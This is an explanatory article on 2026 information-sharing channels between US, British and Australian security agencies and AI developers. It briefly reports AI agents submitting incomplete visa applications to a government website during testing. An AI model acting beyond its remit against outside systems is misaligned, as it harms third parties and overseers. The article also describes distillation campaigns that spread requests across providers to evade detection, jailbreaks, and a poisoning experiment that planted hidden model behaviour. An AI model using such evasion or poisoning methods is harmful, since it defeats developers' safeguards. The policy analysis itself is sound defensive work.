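# Information sharing between national security agencies and AI companies

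## What is shared, by whom, and why the question arises

Information sharing between national security agencies and AI companies is the exchange of knowledge about threats, security flaws and dangerous capabilities. National security agencies are government bodies for intelligence, defence and cyber security, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) or Britain's GCHQ. The most relevant companies are frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each side holds part of this knowledge. Agencies collect intelligence on hostile states and have long experience of weapons and cyberattacks. Developers run the models, so they see how people use them, and they are usually the first to learn what a new model can do. Few people oppose all sharing, but there is disagreement about how far it should go. Some want standing channels,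 some want agencies and companies to tell the public as well, and others would limit sharing to a few narrow matters.

### One campaign, seen from two sides

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Individually, the requests could look harmless. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. But variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, and one group of accounts had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic concluded that these were distillation attacks, in which someone queries a company's model at scale, without permission, to train a rival model on its answers.

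The accounts themselves revealed little about their owners. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the operators used proxy services that resell it. NDTV's *Anthropic Says China, Iran Among Countries That Have Used AI To Aid Spying* reports that in a later episode Anthropic traced 5,380 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that most appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic still named three Chinese companies in its February report (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax), using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that had seen the same actors. A developer can therefore learn a lot about who is behind such accounts without an intelligence agency, but it cannot tell from its own logs what happens inside the other company or what that company's government knows about it.

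US officials later supplied some of this. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling US models and could switch quickly between access methods, as The Straits Times reported in *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. In September the NSA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six companies and described how they spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider would detect the whole campaign. They were careful about the Chinese state's role, writing only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".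 Johnson (2026), in *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, took the advisory to mean that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice without directing it.

The officials' information was also incomplete. Kratsios had named Anthropic's Fable model as a source for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Hamit (2026) reported in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that some industry experts doubted Fable could have been the main source, because the two models came out so close together. China's government had rejected similar accusations before. A developer's records of the requests are probably better evidence of how much Moonshot took from Fable, and when, than anything an agency could learn about Moonshot's servers.

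The same division of knowledge appears beyond distillation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible improvements in AI security. Information and incident sharing came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets. The reasoning was that a few private laboratories face threats from states that no single company can handle. The group was small, and some of the authors work for firms that sell AI security services, although they disclose this and the services are mainly testing, auditing and the monitoring of AI agents.

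### Five kinds of information

The simplest thing to share is a threat indicator, a specific technical sign of an attack, such as a malicious address, file or account pattern. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several from the September advisory: accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately, and pools of accounts that act in coordination. A company can build these indicators into its detection software without knowing who is behind the activity. Many of them soon stop being useful. When Anthropic banned one account in a proxy network, another replaced it, and one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

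Threat intelligence is analysed information on who is attacking or planning to attack, how and why. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a hacking group had used Claude in operations against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets, including phishing and the hijacking of hotel Wi-Fi. The group's methods were consistent with those of Midnight Blizzard, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. A company can safely claim little more than consistency from methods alone. An agency that tracks the same hackers by other means might be able to confirm the link or rule it out.

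Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or the software around it that an attacker can exploit. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, gives jailbreaks and data poisoning as examples in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and data poisoning is the planting of corrupt material in a model's training data. The Forum's members have a reason to share information about vulnerabilities, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. However, information about an unrepaired flaw is just as useful to an attacker.

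Contextual expertise is the specialist knowledge needed to understand what information means, such as which step in making a weapon is hardest. Developers feel the lack of it most in biology. NDTV reported that Anthropic had blocked work by scientists on a dangerous strain of bird flu, the chikungunya virus and toxins. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant harm. A transcript alone may not show whether such work is ordinary research or a step towards a weapon.

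Agencies can contribute this expertise without disclosing it. Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describe two arrangements in the United States. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. National laboratories and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, work on chemical and biological evaluations that use classified datasets. In such evaluations, government specialists can judge the model's answers and tell the company the result without revealing the secret information behind their judgement.

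Most findings about a model's capabilities come from its developer. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned with capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomous action. CSET gives a hypothetical example in which an outside evaluator discovers that a model has become better at hacking, a coordinating body in government receives the report, and the Department of Homeland Security uses it to prepare defences. Companies may resist disclosing such findings for competitive reasons. Governments may also want to keep them quiet while officials work out a response.

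### Directions of flow

Agencies give companies information when, for example, officials warn a developer about a group targeting it. In April 2026 the White House promised to tell US AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, "including the tactics employed and actors involved", according to The Tribune's *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms*. The promise is not evidence of what the companies have since received.

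Information that companies give to governments is easier to document, because the companies announce it. OpenAI banned a cluster of Russia-origin accounts that had spread anti-Ukraine material in Latin America and passed information about the operation to the authorities, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Companies also share information with each other. Anthropic sends technical indicators of distillation to other AI laboratories and to cloud providers, and CSET cites a partnership in which Microsoft and OpenAI monitor attack activity.

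Either side may also share information publicly. The September advisory was public, and two days later Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), partly to help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. Publication reaches small companies, researchers and foreign governments that are not part of any private channel. Attackers can also read what is published and learn which of their habits gave them away.

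### The main bodies

In the United States, the NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center, set up in 2023, works with industry to secure AI systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. A presidential memo of June 2026 directed that office and the FBI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks. CAISI tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

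Britain's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises companies and the public, much as CISA does in the US. But the Centre is part of GCHQ, so a British company that takes its advice is dealing with an intelligence agency, whereas CISA is not part of the US intelligence community.

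### Classification, and what it protects

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people with a clearance and a need to know. The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage officials would expect from its disclosure. The government grants a clearance after a background investigation. A clearance lets a person see material up to a certain level, but only when their work requires that particular item, which is what "need to know" means. An uncleared head of security at an AI company may therefore be unable to read a classified report about an attack on the company's own servers. A cleared head of security can read the report but may not repeat its contents to uncleared engineers, who may be the people able to respond to the attack.

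The sensitive part of a report is often how the agency got the information. Disclosing a report can expose sources and methods, which are the people and techniques an agency uses to collect intelligence. Suppose that US officials learned of Moonshot's internal platform from an informant or an intercepted message. If they published the details, Moonshot could look for the informant or change how its staff communicate, and the officials would learn nothing further. Agencies therefore write a sanitised version, which is less secret because it leaves out whatever would reveal the source. Its readers get a conclusion with little of the evidence for it.

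CSET accepts that some intelligence will be too sensitive to share, but points out that agencies can still pass on what they have learned from running facilities at various levels of security. That knowledge would help developers protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would copy to obtain it.

Unclassified material can carry restrictions too. Cyber security organisations use a labelling scheme called the Traffic Light Protocol to tell recipients how widely they may share a document. The September advisory is marked "TLP:CLEAR", which means anyone may share it.

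### Sharing is different from reporting

Policy debates often run together three activities that the Frontier Model Forum separates. The table condenses its comparison.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
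| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

Sharing is generally voluntary and relies on trust, whereas reporting is usually a legal duty triggered by a defined event. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. What companies must report then depends on how the law defines an incident. If the definition is very broad, the authority receives so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find. The Forum would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels.

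The Forum also warns against letting information sharing trigger a duty to report. If a company must report any problem it describes in a sharing group, it has a reason to say less in the group. This is plausible, but the Forum speaks for companies that would bear the reporting duties, so it has an interest in keeping those duties narrow.

The Frontier Model Forum's own scheme is voluntary. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and the Forum has piloted it among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving detection or designing tests. The Forum still describes sharing with governments as something it plans to explore.

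### How the practice developed

Much of this follows a model from the late 1990s. In 1998 President Bill Clinton issued a directive that encouraged the industries running critical infrastructure to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), whose member companies exchange threat information. The financial sector opened one in 1999, and other sectors followed. Inside government, the turning point was the attacks of 11 September 2001. The official commission found that agencies had held relevant pieces of information without putting them together, and it urged them to replace the culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share". Access to secret networks widened, and the leak of US diplomatic cables in 2010 showed the risk of wider access. Congress later extended the idea to private companies with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives legal protection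 to those that share threat indicators.

AI developers became involved in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included sharing information about AI risks with one another and with governments. According to CSET, a bipartisan group of senators suggested in 2024 that an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI might be appropriate. The Trump administration took up the idea in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security and for federal agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector "as appropriate". It also directs the intelligence agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The plan lists only government bodies as partners for that task and does not specify whether developers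 should receive any of the intelligence.

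## The channels that exist in 2026

By the end of 2026 the United States had several channels between agencies and AI developers. Some were receiving reports, while others existed only as an instruction in a presidential document, with a deadline. The channels also carried different kinds of information, so a company that wanted to tell the government something first had to work out which one to use.

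### Reports to CISA

Since January 2025, CISA has had a published procedure for reports about attacks on AI systems, the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. JCDC is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a standing group through which CISA works with companies, other US agencies and foreign governments. CISA wrote the playbook after two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which about 150 people from agencies, AI companies and foreign governments talked through how they would respond to an imagined attack.

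Much of the playbook explains what a company should send to CISA. CISA wants to know what happened and how staff noticed it, which models or systems the attacker reached, what technical traces the attacker left, how serious the effects are and what the company has done so far. The company also uses the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely CISA may share the report. CISA then checks the report against what it already has, looks for other organisations that the same attack could hit, and warns them or publishes an advisory. In a serious case, it can bring companies and agencies together to plan a response.

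All of this is voluntary, and the playbook imposes no duties on CISA either, so a company that reports an attack cannot count on learning anything in return. The playbook also focuses fairly strictly on cyber security, so it suits a developer that has found an intruder in its systems better than one that has discovered its new model can help with a biological weapon. CISA has also had fewer people to do the work. In February 2026, Cybersecurity Dive described the agency's workforce as depleted and reported that it was trying to rebuild it.

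### Exchange between developers

According to *FMF Information-Sharing*, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 binds only its member firms, although the Forum has a mandate to build an exchange between industry, civil society and government. The agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

The Forum's definition of a threat covers only attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Its examples are possible attackers, their routes of attack and threat indicators. Theft of model weights and distillation both fit easily. It is less clear whether the definition covers a group that opens an ordinary account and asks the model to write phishing emails to a foreign ministry, since that is mainly a threat to the ministry. If the group used a jailbreak, members could still share the jailbreak as a vulnerability.

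xAI was not among the six companies in the pilot, although the Chinese distillation campaigns also targeted its Grok models, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*.

The AI-ISAC in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would be broader. The plan gave the job of setting it up to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC to serve a technology instead of a sector. AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief agencies on their findings. The agencies could then quickly warn businesses and infrastructure operators about, say, a new kind of malware.

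The latest public news of the AI information-sharing center is from 3 February 2026. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and later its acting director, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was circulating in the government, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He knew of no timeline. The center has not publicly launched since.

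Part of the delay comes from concern about duplication. Andersen did not want the government to build something too similar to what companies already had, and hoped to get the design right so that the industry would not feel a need for "a separate, parallel group". By then the Forum's agreement was almost a year old. An AI-ISAC will have to offer developers something the Forum does not, most obviously information from agencies.

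### Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

The most developed of the new channels deals with software flaws, which advanced AI models can now find in very large numbers. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director and in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle.

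A senior White House official told reporters that the clearinghouse was meant to stop people from wasting resources on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities", as Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. For example, several companies might point their models at the same open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, and find one serious flaw and a number of false alarms. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, would then receive many overlapping reports and have to work out which of them matter.

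Companies and researchers can submit flaws found by AI models to Gold Eagle. Its software helps check that each flaw is real and removes duplicates. If a report meets the standards for coordinated disclosure, the system opens a case in VINCE, the platform CISA already uses for such disclosures. ExecutiveGov reported that CISA and the Treasury had launched the software a few weeks after the White House declared the clearinghouse open. CISA describes it as a supplement to the checks that private companies already do.

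In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker gets time to fix it, and the flaw becomes public once users can protect themselves. The parties exchange messages through VINCE, which a team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has run since 2020. The same team has coordinated disclosures since 1988. As the National Law Review points out, only the intake and sorting are new, and the later stages have a long track record.

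Information is supposed to flow both ways. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, one of Gold Eagle's functions is to get validated findings more quickly to software vendors, federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators. But Gold Eagle collects information about software flaws, and has no obvious place for a developer's suspicion that a particular government is behind a set of accounts.

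It is less clear who takes part. The White House declined to name the companies, describing them as open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies. Reuters reports in *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, counted developers of open-source AI models among the participants. These developers are a different group from the maintainers of open-source software, but both may take part.

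The rules were also unfinished at the launch. In July, the National Law Review found no guidance on how a company could join, what confidentiality would cover its submissions or how officials would set priorities. It advised companies to consider whether regulators might use their submissions. The choice of Carnegie Mellon's institute offers some reassurance because, as a federally funded research centre, it must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private industry. A developer would have less to fear from giving the institute a list of unrepaired flaws than from giving it to a competitor. But the Pentagon sponsors the institute while the Treasury leads Gold Eagle, and the legal arrangement between them could affect who sees the data.

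Section 3(b) of the same order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The agencies must respect conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. The developer receives the decision about its model and, where officials think it appropriate, the government's assessment.

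The order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework, and in mid-July Gold reported that the administration had not yet published it. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence. Still, the government had already held back Anthropic's models with an export control ban, since lifted, and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model. A developer deciding whether to volunteer would know that officials could take such steps outside the framework.

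### Memorandum 11 and the October deadline

The White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), three days after the order. Most of it is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers, and its call for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" is part of that aim. Section 4(c), the part about protecting developers, gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI, including against distillation.

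The section lists what a partnership may contain:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

The NSA already gives defence contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious addresses, so the last item could be put into practice fairly quickly. Of the US channels, this one comes closest to a standing route for intelligence agencies to tell developers what they know. But the text uses the word "may", so a partnership that offered only advice on the physical security of data centres would satisfy it.

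CISA, the FBI and CAISI are not among the bodies that section 4(c) puts in charge. Agencies must coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". A developer could therefore deal with the NSA about threats, CAISI about testing and CISA about incidents, without any of the three knowing much about its dealings with the other two.

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. No agency or company appears to have announced a partnership under section 4(c), but that is weak evidence that none exists, because the memorandum does not require an announcement and both sides would have reasons to keep quiet about an arrangement that covers staff vetting and the protection of data centres. The NSA shows some signs of being willing to share information. David Imbordino, who runs its Cybersecurity Directorate, has argued for sharing as much as possible with industry, even information the agency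 is less confident in, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Public-Private Threat Sharing Could Give Defenders an Edge*. He reasoned that attackers now move much faster, and that companies can act on an early warning and send back what they find.

The memorandum also links sharing to the government's role as a customer. Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially alter an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads may make exceptions of up to a year on grounds that include threat intelligence sharing. This ground is evidently meant for an agency that is in dispute with a developer but still needs to exchange intelligence with it. The agency head must report the exception to the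 White House in writing within 30 days.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and report the results to an independent committee of its board. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

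The accord adds very little as a channel to agencies. The auditors report their findings to the company's own board. The regular meetings could become another place for developers to compare what they have seen, this time with xAI included. But Amazon and Microsoft, which took part in the Forum's pilot, are not among the six.

The body that followed, the Super Intelligence Force, has more to do with agencies. Trump announced it on 4 October to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) that would run out in mid-February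 2027. The charter allows an extension or a transfer of the work to a government agency (Hindustan Times, *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal).

At its first meeting, the Force agreed to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, is in charge of building the system. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But two days later Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's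 website during testing.

In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this looks more like incident reporting than information sharing. Companies notify the government, and the Force has not described sending them intelligence in return. Its leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". The Force also plans a coordination committee with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Force. When a company's own product caused the problem, as with the visa applications, it seems reasonable that the people who receive the warning can also enforce the law. But a developer with a tentative suspicion about some foreign accounts has more reason to hesitate before telling them.

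Michael briefed the Force on 12 November about national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cyber security information, according to the latest account of progress, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The standards were still in preparation. Members also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, a month before CISA 2015 was due to expire. Homeland Security has a new council, ANCHOR-CI, for talks with those operators, but its charter omits the liability protections participants had under an earlier council, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

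CISA has been missing from the public discussion of the Force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the Force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA also already has a playbook for AI incidents and a working system for vulnerabilities. If Michael's team designs its notification system separately, companies may have to report the same event twice, in different forms, to offices that do not share information with each other.

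### British and Australian practice

Britain has fewer separate channels. A company that wants help with a cyberattack goes to GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. Under the Industry 100 scheme, companies lend staff to the Centre part-time while continuing to pay them. This avoids some of the difficulty of writing things down for outsiders, because the industry specialists join the government team. The AI Security Institute's model tests also depend on agreement with developers.

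British law makes it easy to give information to an intelligence agency. Under section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, a person who discloses something to GCHQ for the purposes of its work does not breach a duty of confidence, although data protection law still applies. The same section lets GCHQ use information it obtained for one of its functions in any of the others. If a developer reports suspicious accounts to protect its customers, GCHQ may therefore also use the details for foreign intelligence work.

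Australia has put more weight on limiting how the government uses what companies share. Its Cyber Security Centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to GCHQ. Stephanie Crowe, who heads the Centre, said at the conference covered by GovCIO Media & Research that the government had worked on legislation so that it could use information from industry only for security purposes. The main rule, called "limited use" and dating from 2024, restricts what the Directorate may do with details a company volunteers about an incident, and stops regulators from using those details against the company in most civil cases. It does not give the company immunity, because regulators can still gather the same facts with their own powers and criminal law still applies.

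Crowe also said that companies that inform a government often "don't actually get feedback on what we've used it for" or learn whether it was valuable, and that Australia has tried to build such feedback into the process. Crowe was describing the Centre's own work, which doesn't show whether Australian companies find the feedback useful. Feedback need not reveal anything secret. An agency can tell a developer that an indicator matched activity elsewhere, or that it was a false alarm, without explaining how it knows, and the developer can then adjust what it looks for. Neither CISA's playbook nor the Super Intelligence Force's published plans promise US companies such feedback.

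### One cluster of accounts, followed through the US channels

Suppose a US developer finds 60 accounts using its model to write phishing emails to engineers at American water companies. The same accounts have asked the model to look for flaws in a program the engineers use to control pumps remotely, and it has found one. The users' working hours and methods resemble those of a hacking group that US officials link to a foreign intelligence service. The developer closes the accounts and wants to know whether the group is behind them, whether the group has accounts with other AI companies, and who should warn the water companies.

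| Channel | Who takes part | What passes, and which way | Rules | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA playbook | CISA, companies, partner agencies | Incidents and indicators to CISA; warnings outward | Voluntary; sender sets limits on onward sharing | Published January 2025 |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Flaws, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, between members | Voluntary; safety and security uses only | Piloted among six companies |
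| AI-ISAC | AI companies and agencies | Threat information, probably both ways | Undecided | No public launch |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, infrastructure operators, agencies | Software flaws in; validated findings out | Voluntary; confidentiality terms unclear at launch | Operating |
| Order 14409, section 3(b) | Developers and agencies | Early model access in; decision on the model's status out | Voluntary; use and nondisclosure limits | Not yet public in mid-July |
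| Memorandum 11, section 4(c) | Willing companies; intelligence, defence and energy agencies | May include threat intelligence | Set by each partnership | Outcome not public |
| Super Intelligence Force notifications | AI companies and the government | Warnings to the government | Voluntary so far; mandatory reporting under consideration | In preparation |

The software flaw is the easiest to handle. The developer submits it to Gold Eagle, which checks it and opens a case in VINCE, and the maker of the pump software writes a fix. That could close one way into the water companies, but it would not stop the phishing emails. The 60 accounts are not a software flaw, so they need another channel.

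The developer can send the account details to other members of the Frontier Model Forum, if the members define threats to a model broadly. Those companies can then search their own records for the same payment methods and internet addresses. But this search covers only members' records, and a group that has lost its accounts with one developer may return through a reseller or an aggregator, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through one connection. In their September advisory on distillation, the NSA, the FBI and CISA recommended comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. The Forum's agreement does not cover aggregators, and the AI-ISAC, which might, has not opened.

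CISA is the best available route for reaching the water companies. The developer can follow the playbook and send CISA the phishing texts, the indicators and a list of the targets. CISA can then contact the utilities directly, which a developer might struggle to do for dozens of small local operators. This part could work within days if CISA has the staff.

The case would most likely stall on the question of who is behind the accounts. CISA does not collect foreign intelligence, so it would have to ask the NSA or the FBI. If the NSA recognises the group from intercepted messages, its answer is classified. If nobody at the developer has a clearance, the agency has to write a sanitised version or say nothing, and the playbook sets no deadline for either. If the developer has a partnership under section 4(c), that could provide cleared contacts and an agreed way to reply. The Super Intelligence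 Force's system might eventually take the original report as one of its "other issues", but as described so far it would send the developer's warning to the government without returning any information to the developer.

The distillation campaigns give some idea of how long a public answer can take. Nearly seven months passed between Anthropic's report in February 2026 and the agencies' advisory of 8 September, which describes activity going back to late 2024. Officials may well have warned developers privately in the meantime, as the White House had promised in April. If they did not, and a reply about the 60 accounts took as long, the hackers would have had plenty of time to open new accounts and try the water companies again.

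## The case for standing channels between agencies and developers

Supporters of much deeper exchange point out that a handful of private companies own model weights that took billions of dollars of research to produce and that foreign governments want to steal. Spies are already trying to get inside US technology companies. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get IT jobs.

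RAND, a US research organisation, grades the protection of model weights on a five-level scale, and the highest level should withstand the most capable states. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a developer could reach level 4 in two to three years with private money, but that level 5 would take at least five years and require help from national security agencies. Developers also have little commercial reason to pay for level 5, because much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country.

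Companies also cannot find out what hostile governments are planning. A developer can study the attacks that reach its own systems, but it cannot intercept a foreign ministry's messages, and hacking into the attackers' computers would break US law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists access to classified intelligence among the government capabilities that no private company can replicate. Developers have been hiring from the US intelligence agencies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. A former CIA officer knows how foreign spies recruit people, but no longer receives the CIA's reports.

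Agencies, in turn, have limited knowledge of what developers are building. When the government paid for a new technology, it could write security requirements into the contract and its own staff saw the work, but private money pays for frontier AI. Rosen and Covino point out in *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that companies typically use their most advanced models internally before they release them, or instead of releasing them. The government's testing agreements appear to cover only models meant for release, so agencies may know least about the most capable ones. Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, testified that more powerful models would require "trusted and credible channels" for getting information out of the industry.

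Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that it works badly for agencies and developers to contact each other only when something goes wrong. Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that counters weapons of mass destruction, describes the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 as a "pickup game" in which government and industry invented the rules as they went. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that members of Congress were criticising the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August.

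Much of what agencies and companies need in a crisis takes a long time to prepare. The office that investigates people for clearances already has a backlog. A company with no cleared staff, secure room or confidentiality agreement will not get them in the days after an attack. Officials and engineers who have never worked together will also find it harder to trust each other's account of events. Supporters conclude that the channels must be permanent and that people must be cleared before a crisis.

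This reasoning is more convincing for secret warnings than for disputes like the one in June. A standing channel might have given officials and Anthropic the same facts sooner, but they could still have disagreed about how much risk those facts implied.

### Five proposals

In the most modest plan, published by CSET in July 2025, agencies would share intelligence and security practices through existing bodies. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to improve security at AI companies. In the least intrusive, which resembles CSET's plan, companies regulate themselves and the government helps with intelligence, security tests and staff vetting.

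In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call for an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) with developers as members. They are mainly concerned about tampering. For example, an attacker could plant text in training data so that a coding model writes insecure software for American users. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes.

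Rosen and Covino's plan, from May 2026, would make the Director of National Intelligence the hub for information about AI risks. Hersman's plan, published two months later, is the most ambitious. It calls for a new AI Threat Fusion Center to exchange classified information, starting with biological risks, where much of the relevant intelligence is secret. Hersman notes that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has also recommended more sharing with industry.

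| Proposal | Who would run it | Who would hold clearances | What would flow | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Existing agencies, with the Frontier Model Forum as a contact point | Not specified | Threat intelligence both ways; security practice to companies | Mostly existing powers and budgets |
| Mitch and colleagues | One lead agency, possibly CISA or the NSA | Vetted company staff, unless sanitised versions are enough | Warnings to companies; findings back to agencies | Clearer legal protection; more testers and vetting staff |
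| Banerjee and Aarne | Department of Homeland Security | Not specified | Attacker profiles and alerts to companies; incidents and new attack methods to agencies | Legal protection for sharing attacks on models |
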